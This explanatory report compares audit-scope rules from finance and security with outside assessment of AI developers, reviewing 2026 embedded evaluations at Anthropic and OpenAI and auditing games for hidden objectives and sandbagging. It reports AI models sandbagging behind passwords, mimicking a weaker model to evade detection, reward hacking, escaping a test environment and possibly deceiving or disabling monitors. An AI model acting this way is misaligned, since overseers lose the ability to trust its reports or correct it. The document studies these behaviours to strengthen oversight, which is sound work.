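Companies that buy online services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security. The report can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy if the provider chooses. The provider's management writes a description of the system, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether that description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. A Type 1 report covers a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout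 a period, often six to twelve months.

Many providers depend on subcontractors, for example for data centres, and can treat them in two ways in the description of their system. Under the *inclusive method*, the description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. The subcontractor must cooperate and provide its own written statement about its controls. Under the *carve-out method*, the description names the subcontracted service and the controls the provider expects the subcontractor to have, but the accountant does not test those controls and states this exclusion in the opinion. A careful reader then asks for the subcontractor's own report and checks that its dates and controls match those in the provider's report.

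A carve-out can exclude the part that matters most. Suppose a small company sells a coding agent but rents the model from a large AI developer. In a carve-out report, the accountant could test the company's passwords, logs and staff procedures without examining the model, its training or the developer's filters. The report would be accurate, and it might satisfy a customer who wanted to know whether the company protects customers' source code, but it would not help one who wanted to know whether the agent gives a false account of its work.

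### Scope limitations in financial audits

Financial auditors have the most developed rules for missing evidence. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the international auditing standard-setter IAASB, applies when an auditor cannot give a company's accounts a clean opinion, either because the accounts are wrong or because a *scope limitation* prevents the auditor from getting enough evidence to tell. For example, managers may stop the auditor from watching staff count the stock, a fire may have destroyed the records, or the company may have appointed the auditor after the count.

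A refusal is a scope limitation only if it leaves the auditor without enough evidence. If the auditor can get that evidence another way, the opinion can still be clean.

If the auditor still cannot obtain the evidence, they have to judge what errors it might have revealed, and this judgement determines the type of opinion they give. Errors are *material* if they could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Their effects are *pervasive* if they are not confined to specific items, if they are confined but could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures fundamental to understanding the accounts.

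| Situation | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the matter the evidence did not settle. In a *disclaimer of opinion*, the auditor gives no opinion. A single item can lead to a disclaimer if it is large enough.

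When managers impose the limitation after the auditor has accepted the job, the auditor has to follow a fixed sequence.

1. Ask the managers to remove the limitation.
2. If they refuse, inform the people who supervise them, such as the board, and look for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is none and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
4. If they are also pervasive, and a qualification would not convey how serious the situation is, withdraw from the audit where the law allows it. Otherwise, disclaim an opinion.

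Managers cannot easily avoid this sequence by writing the limitation into the contract. Under a companion standard, ISA 210, an auditor who expects a proposed limitation to lead to a disclaimer must not accept the job as an audit unless the law requires it. IAASB also notes that a limitation from management may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. A refusal therefore leaves the auditor with less evidence and may also be a reason to suspect that the missing evidence would reveal a problem.

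The rules on wording prevent a weak audit from looking like a strong one. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must write that it was "engaged" to audit the accounts, not that it audited them. That auditor's report also cannot include a clean opinion on selected items under the same accounting rules, because readers could mistake it for reassurance about the whole. The Irish regulator, IAASA, kept these rules when it revised *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) in May 2026 for accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026. The standard also bars auditors from using "subject to" to word a qualification, because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough.

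The Irish version also requires auditors of banks, listed companies and other public-interest entities to report to the regulator information that could lead to a qualified opinion or a refusal to give an opinion. Auditors who stop auditing an Irish company generally have to notify IAASA within a month and, if they resigned, give the reason. An overseer can therefore learn about a blocked audit even if the auditor never publishes an opinion.

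### The practices compared

| Practice | Who draws the boundary | What the reviewer receives | Treatment of excluded parts | What the final statement may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The organisation, in agreement with the testers | From a list of addresses to an insider's account or source code | Named on an exclude list | What the testers found in the listed systems |
| Common Criteria | The developer, sometimes within a protection profile | Design evidence from EAL1, source code from EAL4 | Assumptions about the environment | The stated version met its requirements at the stated level |
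| PCI DSS | The organisation, under rules that the assessor checks | Documents, staff interviews, settings and samples of systems | Out of scope only if isolated, with tests of the isolation | Compliance within the stated scope at the time |
| FedRAMP | The provider, subject to federal acceptance | Security plan, data flows, and access for testing controls | Provider identifies outside services and their risks | An official accepted the risk of the described service |
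| SOC 2 | The provider's management | System description and evidence of controls | Subcontractors carved out by name or included | An opinion on the described controls, on a date or over a period |
| Financial audit (ISA 705) | Accounting rules and the auditor's need for evidence | Whatever the auditor needs, unless something prevents it | Qualification or disclaimer if the effects could be material | A clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or none |

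### What carries over to AI

The exclude list would be the easiest rule to adopt. Anyone relying on an assessment could see what the assessor had no access to, such as the training data or internal deployments. This is often difficult now because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the operator and the assessor usually agree on access in a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. An AI assessor's list should also give the operator's reasons for each exclusion, so that readers can distinguish an exclusion that protects customers' privacy from one that protects the operator's reputation. Charnock and colleagues propose that operators grant every request from embedded assessors unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain that reason to the assessor.

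PCI DSS offers a good rule for internal deployments. It treats a connected system as in scope until tests show that the isolation works. An assessor following this rule would include an AI operator's closed test environment unless testers had tried and failed to get out of it, even if the operator argued that an unreleased model was irrelevant to outsiders because it ran only there. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which internal models escaped from such an environment, strongly supports that default.

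Common Criteria does not let an evaluation claim an assurance level while omitting one of its requirements, and the same rule would help with levels of AI access. If a level requires word probabilities, logs and the system prompt, an assessor without the logs should not claim that level "with minor exceptions". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels which, unlike Common Criteria's EALs, widen the scope of the audit as they rise, as well as requiring deeper evidence. At the lower levels, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely more on what the company tells them. At the higher levels, they examine more of the company and take less on trust. The wider scope makes it harder to earn a high level for a small and harmless component.

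The ISA 705 rules would change the verdict on the invented coding agent. Its operator claims that it deceives neither users nor the company's staff, but the assessor cannot examine how the staff use it. The missing evidence concerns half the claim, so its possible effects are pervasive, and the assessor would have to withdraw or disclaim an opinion. The assessor could not also give a clean opinion about users in the same report. It could accept a separate job to assess a claim about the released product alone, as long as the report made that limit obvious. If the operator had withheld only the logs from one small group of customers, a qualified opinion might be enough.

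Another ISA 705 rule may matter more for AI than for accounts. In extremely rare cases, an auditor who has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties must still disclaim an opinion, because the uncertainties might interact and their combined effect is unclear. The layers of an AI system interact all the time, so an assessor who found nothing wrong with any single layer might still have to disclaim an opinion.

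### Where the borrowed rules fail

PCI DSS and FedRAMP start by tracing data, which gives them a reasonably clear starting point. An organisation can search its systems for card numbers because they have a known format, but assessors can't search for deception that way. Training rewards may encourage it, a system prompt may suppress it, and a log may be the only record of it. An AI assessment that covered everything likely to affect such behaviour would include nearly all nine layers and hardly narrow the search. The PCI approach works much better for claims about containment, such as whether an internal agent can reach the internet, because testers can map connections and try to cross them.

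Standards bodies have started to work on where to draw the boundary of the system being evaluated. In a March statement, CCUF (2026), a forum for users of the Common Criteria, listed an international project that reconsiders the concept of a target of evaluation for new and existing technologies, and another that would extend the criteria to AI functions. Until standards bodies agree on a boundary, two assessors could examine different sets of layers and both report that they had evaluated "the system".

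Financial auditors also have an advantage over AI assessors in judging whether a gap is pervasive. Accounting rules determine what a company's accounts must contain, and an auditor can compare a missing item with the totals in those accounts. The totals may be wrong, but the auditor can test them. An AI assessor has no standard list of models, logs and internal uses, and no agreed threshold for a material amount of deception. One hidden session in a million could be trivial if the agent overstated its test results, or decisive if it disabled its own monitor. An assessor can still distinguish between qualified opinions and disclaimers, but has to state the threshold and defend the judgement in each case.

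Sampling is also less reliable for AI systems. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that scanning a small sample of computers can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, especially if the organisation manages them centrally and configures them alike. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, but their behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and files they receive. A sample from ordinary customer sessions could miss behaviour that occurs only in long tasks with wide permissions. The assessor therefore has to sample situations as well as copies, which requires someone to know which situations exist.

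The established review schedules are also too slow. A yearly penetration test or a twelve-month SOC 2 period relies on the system staying roughly the same between reviews. Common Criteria avoids relying on this by certifying an exact version and handling the maintenance of assurance during use separately. For an AI service that changes every week, that certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

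A rule that requires a new review after any "significant change", as in PCI DSS, solves only part of this problem. A merchant usually knows when it has added a server that handles card data, but an AI operator may not know whether one new sentence in a system prompt will affect the system's honesty until somebody tests it. Reviewing every change in full would be impractical, but letting the operator decide which changes are significant would give it control over when the assessor returns.

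Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing parts of the system, such as governance, in depth from time to time, monitor fast-changing parts automatically, and start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Auditors would attach to each finding the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and the finding would lapse when a key condition no longer held. Charnock and colleagues go further for internal uses of AI and recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They accept periodic reviews only as an interim arrangement. Under either approach, the assessor needs broader access, because they must also see changes as the operator makes them.

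## The access that outside assessors of AI systems now receive

At the start of 2026, outside assessors were far from having the continuous access that a fast-changing system calls for. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluations for their January paper on tests of dangerous capabilities and found that outside evaluators often could only query a model. The evaluators also received limited information, much of which they could not verify, and had days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By November, Anthropic had given one small team of assessors a place inside the company, and OpenAI had agreed to take in four, on very different terms.

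### Scales for access and for assurance

Two papers from January 2026 offer a vocabulary for comparing terms of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to describe an assessor's access to a model during one evaluation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with a low risk of large-scale harm |
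| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Black-box access can be more useful if the developer also provides a "helpful-only" copy, which does not refuse requests, with the filters switched off. The assessor can then compare this copy with the ordinary version and estimate what the filters contribute. Testing only after release is much worse, because filters may hide what the model can do, limits on the number of queries may leave the sample too small, and any danger the assessor finds has already reached the public.

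At AL2, word probabilities make the results more precise. An assessor can use them to calculate how often a model gives a certain short answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. AL3 adds the ability to study activations and retrain the model. Higher levels can also come with details of the training data, the settings in use, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. More time also helps, because assessors can design tests for the particular model, find errors in them and run them again. The evaluations in the survey ranged from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days.

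AL1 is feasible now, and some developers already provide parts of AL2. AL3 is harder because assessors could leak what they learn. An assessor who sees word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and one who studies the filters may learn how to evade them. Assessors who work for several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents and records of every file an assessor opens. They are less confident about cryptographic tools that would let an assessor analyse a model without seeing its secrets, because these are still inefficient for very large computations and some require all parties to be online at once.

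Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how much confidence an audit can justify. In January they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the starting point for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company.

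AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company they audit, which would require them to establish that the information they had seen was complete. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to start piloting both levels anyway, so that the methods exist when they are needed.

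The similar names can mislead readers. An assessor could have white-box access to a company's best-known model, which is AL3 depth, and still offer no more than AAL-1 because the assessor had no access to the rest of the company. The reverse also seems possible, since a broad audit of governance and monitoring might use very little access to the network itself.

### What the rules require

Binding rules specify little about the access private assessors must receive. In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code allows three standards of appropriateness: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. It does not specify what access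 would meet each one.

Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though they expect the match to change over time. Their interpretation does not bind regulators. If it is right, a developer could in some cases let assessors query a system, give them very little information, and still call the access appropriate.

Public authorities have much stronger rights. Under the AI Act (2024), the European Commission's AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models, the Commission can have its own staff or independent experts evaluate the model. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer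 that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026. But the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, so the office may have less power over a model that a company uses only internally.

AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a professional standard for external evaluations. It sets minimum conditions, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. The access required therefore depends on the claim being assessed, much as it does in the definition of needed scope. Developers do not have to follow the standard.

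In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. One of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had later agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

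Neither deadline had passed by the first week of December. Their order is awkward because the companies will have to choose auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a very narrow scope.

### The September pledges

Assessors had access to unreleased models before the autumn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public details METR could use in the public report.

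In that exercise, the companies chose and delivered the information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more open-ended access in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge, which calls on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models are trained and how they turn out. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and compared it to regulators' practice of sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

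OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the release of details about the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and that Altman also used the phrase "employee-like access".

Neither phrase settled the practical terms. Ten days after Altman's promise, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One of the principles would give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor published it. Security researchers often accept such delays, and the case for them is strong when criminals could exploit the flaw, but weaker when the finding is about a model's honesty. By the time an overseer reads such a finding,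 the company may have changed the system, and the overseer would have to work out whether the finding still applies.

At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed three ways the pledges could achieve little: evaluators might not get the access they need, might have too few resources, or might find that their results have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposed organising the work around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute. This helps with access, because both sides can discuss what each claim requires before the work begins.

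### METR at Anthropic

Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) wrote that they could use the internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

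A review that METR published five days later under older terms shows the value of these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or stop its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. But they could judge only Anthropic's own account, and they had no logs in which to find any incident that Anthropic might have left out.

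On 5 November, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly because evidence about faster AI development might help competitors speed up too.

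The light review was published in full, while the deep one was published without much of its evidence. An assessor who has seen more secrets has more that the company may want to remove, so giving the assessor more access can leave the public with less. METR's staff may have known far more about Anthropic in November than their colleagues did when they reviewed the August report, yet readers had to take more of the argument on trust.

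The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Outside experts, who might have interpreted it differently, cannot examine it. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

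Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the companies it evaluates. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face much stricter rules on such relationships.

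Gyges's point about authority seems harder to answer than the one about friendships. Anthropic grants the access and can withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner. The power to withdraw access gives a company influence over its assessor even if the company never uses that power. METR's published conclusions may still be sound, and its openness about redactions counts in its favour, but an overseer cannot tell from a finished report whether this influence affected what the assessor chose to ask for.

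### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside neural networks. Each assesses a separate subject and has its own access. The following table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

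| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Layers opened | Limits on the work | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for the company's own risk team | Access depends on Anthropic's continued consent | No company veto; redactions allowed; METR can disclose their effect |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some staff | Scoped access; substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is involved | Two public reports; redactions of confidential information; limits on using what staff say |
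| METR at OpenAI | A first assessment, with a second agreed in outline | Checkpoints to query, records of training and tests, monitoring records | First phase covers a single training run | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
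| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Focus on monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research has the broadest subject of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to assess: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

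These claims need different kinds of evidence. Training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training are relevant to the first. An assessor can test the second by querying models, preferably without filters. The third depends on logs of real work inside the company, and good results on the other three would not make up for missing logs. For the fourth, Apollo needs the reasoning text and some way to tell whether it leaves out what drove the model's actions.

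In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards attempts that score better. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This freedom matters because an assessor who must follow the company's list of tests will tend to miss the same problems the company does. But OpenAI chose the run, so the assessment might not cover a smaller run that had trained a model to cheat.

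Unlike the rest of the work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work could be very useful inside the company and still give an outside overseer little to rely on.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. It may also use some of its own tests. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight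 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any such model. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, including those on internal models. The public report will tell regulators and customers nothing about these models, even if Transluce finds a serious fault. This exclusion matters because the models behind the Hugging Face incident were internal.

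Similar limits apply to conversations with staff. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable, since a casual remark may be mistaken or taken out of context. A truthful employee could still tell Apollo where to look, but if the evidence lies outside Apollo's access, Apollo may be unable to publish what the employee said.

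The January scales do not fit these arrangements neatly. Transluce's access could count as black-box or grey-box, because the two papers classify raw reasoning text differently. Its access is better on information and time than on depth, since it has internal test results and training transcripts, and six weeks is longer than most outside evaluators have had. If an assessor had to meet every condition of a level before claiming it, Transluce might have to report AL1, which would understate what the transcripts add. METR's position at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because the team can look across the company and relies less on documents written for it. OpenAI's four assessments might together cover a good deal, but only if someone can combine their findings.

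### How employee-like the access is

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole, though he welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord commits OpenAI to less, so the company may well be meeting its terms without fulfilling the pledge.

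Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he also had first-hand knowledge of the subject because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

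OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen them for their importance to key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

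Choosing access in this way has some merit. Charnock and colleagues describe "least privilege", the practice of limiting an auditor to the information the job requires, as a normal safeguard in other industries. A company that opened every private message to four outside organisations would risk its security and its employees' privacy. An assessor checking a narrow enough claim may not need access to Slack.

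But least privilege assumes that someone already knows what the job requires. Employees often learn about problems by accident, from a complaint in a chat or a colleague who mentions a strange result over lunch. Von Arx likewise said that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. An assessor confined to a list of approved people and records can test the claims on the list quite well, but is much less likely to discover a model, an incident or a monitoring failure that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly the better of the two for finding such omissions.

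### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported the statement on 5 December, along with OpenAI's reply that Meinke had mischaracterised its position. Safety groups also disputed OpenAI's account and said the access was too limited to support any judgement.

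The published terms are vague enough to allow such a dispute. Apollo Research announced that it would study models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", though with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first of two stages. Both adjectives give whoever selects the material wide discretion. If OpenAI's narrow reading applied only to the first stage, the two accounts might be partly compatible, but Meinke wrote about the assessment as a whole.

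If Meinke is right, Apollo might still be able to assess part of one of the four claims, by saying whether the training it saw rewarded subversion. It could not extend that answer to the rest of the same model's training, let alone to other models. It would have to leave the other three claims open. One of these is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which Apollo could assess almost none of because the evidence comes from after training.

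## What assessors find, and miss, with different access

It is hard to tell how much an assessor such as Apollo misses when its scope is narrow, because nobody has a full list of a real system's faults to compare with the findings. Researchers get around this with *auditing games*. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it with whatever access the rules allow. The organisers know the flaw, so they can count what the searchers missed. These games mainly measure *d* in the clean-audit formula, the probability of detecting a fault that lies within the granted scope.

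### Searching for planted flaws

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), describes a game in which four teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access.

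This suggests that deeper access helps, but one team's failure could also be due to skill or luck. The game was also forgiving, because every team examined the same guilty model and none could lose by accusing an innocent one.

Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests of it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute with partners, which added models that did not sandbag. Three or four people prepared five models. Two hid some of their abilities unless the input contained a password. The other three hid nothing, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

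An opposing team of similar size received the weights and test results of all five models. It also had a small model it knew to be harmless, for comparison. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for each model that was not, with evidence a referee could follow.

The assessors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models on up to sixteen correct worked examples. They received no feedback on their performance between the two phases.

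| Model | What it was | Searchers' probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its abilities on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its abilities on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless and simply weak | 95% | 95% |

The searchers judged one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two and a half correct judgments on average.

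The assessors misjudged Cedar at first, writing that it was the only one of the five models fit for release. Its makers had trained it to copy the probabilities that a much weaker model gives to each possible next word, so its mistakes looked exactly like a weak model's genuine mistakes, and reading more transcripts would not have helped much.

The searchers also had probes that might have helped. The probes flagged one of the deceptive models on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as the double negatives. The team could not validate the scores or explain them well, so it relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

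Training access exposed Cedar, because its scores rose sharply after a single correct example. Later analysis showed that one correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some innocent models, so a jump did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging but not rely on it to detect sandbagging. Removing it may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do, whether the model had been hiding the ability or had just learned to show it.

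The verdict on Oak got worse as access improved. The searchers were allowed to train Oak on the hacking tasks where it hid its ability, but they weren't given enough time to try. Taylor and colleagues think the searchers would probably have caught it if they had.

Yew was a copy of the small model that the searchers already trusted, padded with network layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger. Its poor results reflected its real ability. The rules forbade the searchers to work out which original model each of the five came from, so they judged Yew by what a model of its apparent size should be able to do. A reliable record of Yew's origin, which is outside-the-box information, would have settled whether it was underperforming on purpose. The searchers did not settle this with access to the weights and 240 person-hours of work.

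The experiment covered only ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and one team of searchers, so it cannot provide a general detection rate. Detection may have been harder than in real audits because the makers trained the concealment directly into the models. A model that had to plan its sandbagging in its reasoning text might be easier to catch. But detection may also have been easier, because the makers were not allowed to train their models against white-box detectors, a rule that a dishonest developer would not have to follow.

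### Extra tools that made an investigator worse

AuditBench covers many more models, 56 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of training it into a model with two methods of stopping the model from admitting it.

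An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, did the searching. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one of them correct. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
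|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box tools that the agent had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

*Prefilling* sets the first words of a model's reply. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message, and in *text completion* it continues plain text without chat formatting. The agent gained nothing from these methods when it had to work out how to use them on its own. It did much better when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

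The white-box tools read or changed the model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They hardly helped on models that had learned from example conversations. Where developers had also explicitly penalised confessions, the white-box tools lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The models that combined example conversations with these penalties were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

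Extra access can hurt an investigation, even though an investigator could in principle ignore it. The agent could write only 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run, so following a misleading clue left less room to follow a good one. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false reports. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. It also frequently borrowed Petri's theories and missed behaviours that it would normally have found by asking.

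Even good clues did not always help. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, one white-box tool pointed to internal features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for the faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool reveals relevant evidence but the investigator does not know what to make of it.

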